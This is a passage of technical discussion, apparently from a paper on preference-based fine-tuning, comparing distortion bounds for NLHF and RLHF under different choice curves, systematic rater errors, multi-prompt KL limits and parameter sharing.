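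The logistic curve matters less. The proofs for NLHF and for the lower bound use only the curve's slope at zero and its height at a difference of 1. They also work for other symmetric curves that flatten steadily as the difference grows, though the value of the bound changes. If errors follow a normal distribution and people still choose a response worth 1 over one worth 0 in 99.3% of cases, as they do under the logistic curve at β = 5, the best possible distortion is 2.0 instead of 2.5.

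Systematic errors are more serious. If most people prefer a confident wrong answer that they would reject after checking it, win rates measure the answer's appeal rather than its value, and no choice of β or curve corrects this.

Gölz and colleagues also analyse one prompt at a time, which they say separates the effect of disagreement from the problem of predicting preferences on new prompts. NLHF's guarantee extends to many prompts, even if they share a single KL limit, because the proof still holds when its inequalities are averaged over prompts. The bound of 2D(β) for RLHF extends only if there is no KL limit, because training can then optimise each prompt separately.

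Both extensions assume that win rates or rewards are accurate for every prompt, and that the model can change its answer to one prompt without affecting its answers to others. A real network shares its parameters across prompts, so changing one answer may change others. The set of policies it can represent may also not be convex, in which case there may be no policy that wins at least half of its comparisons against every other policy.
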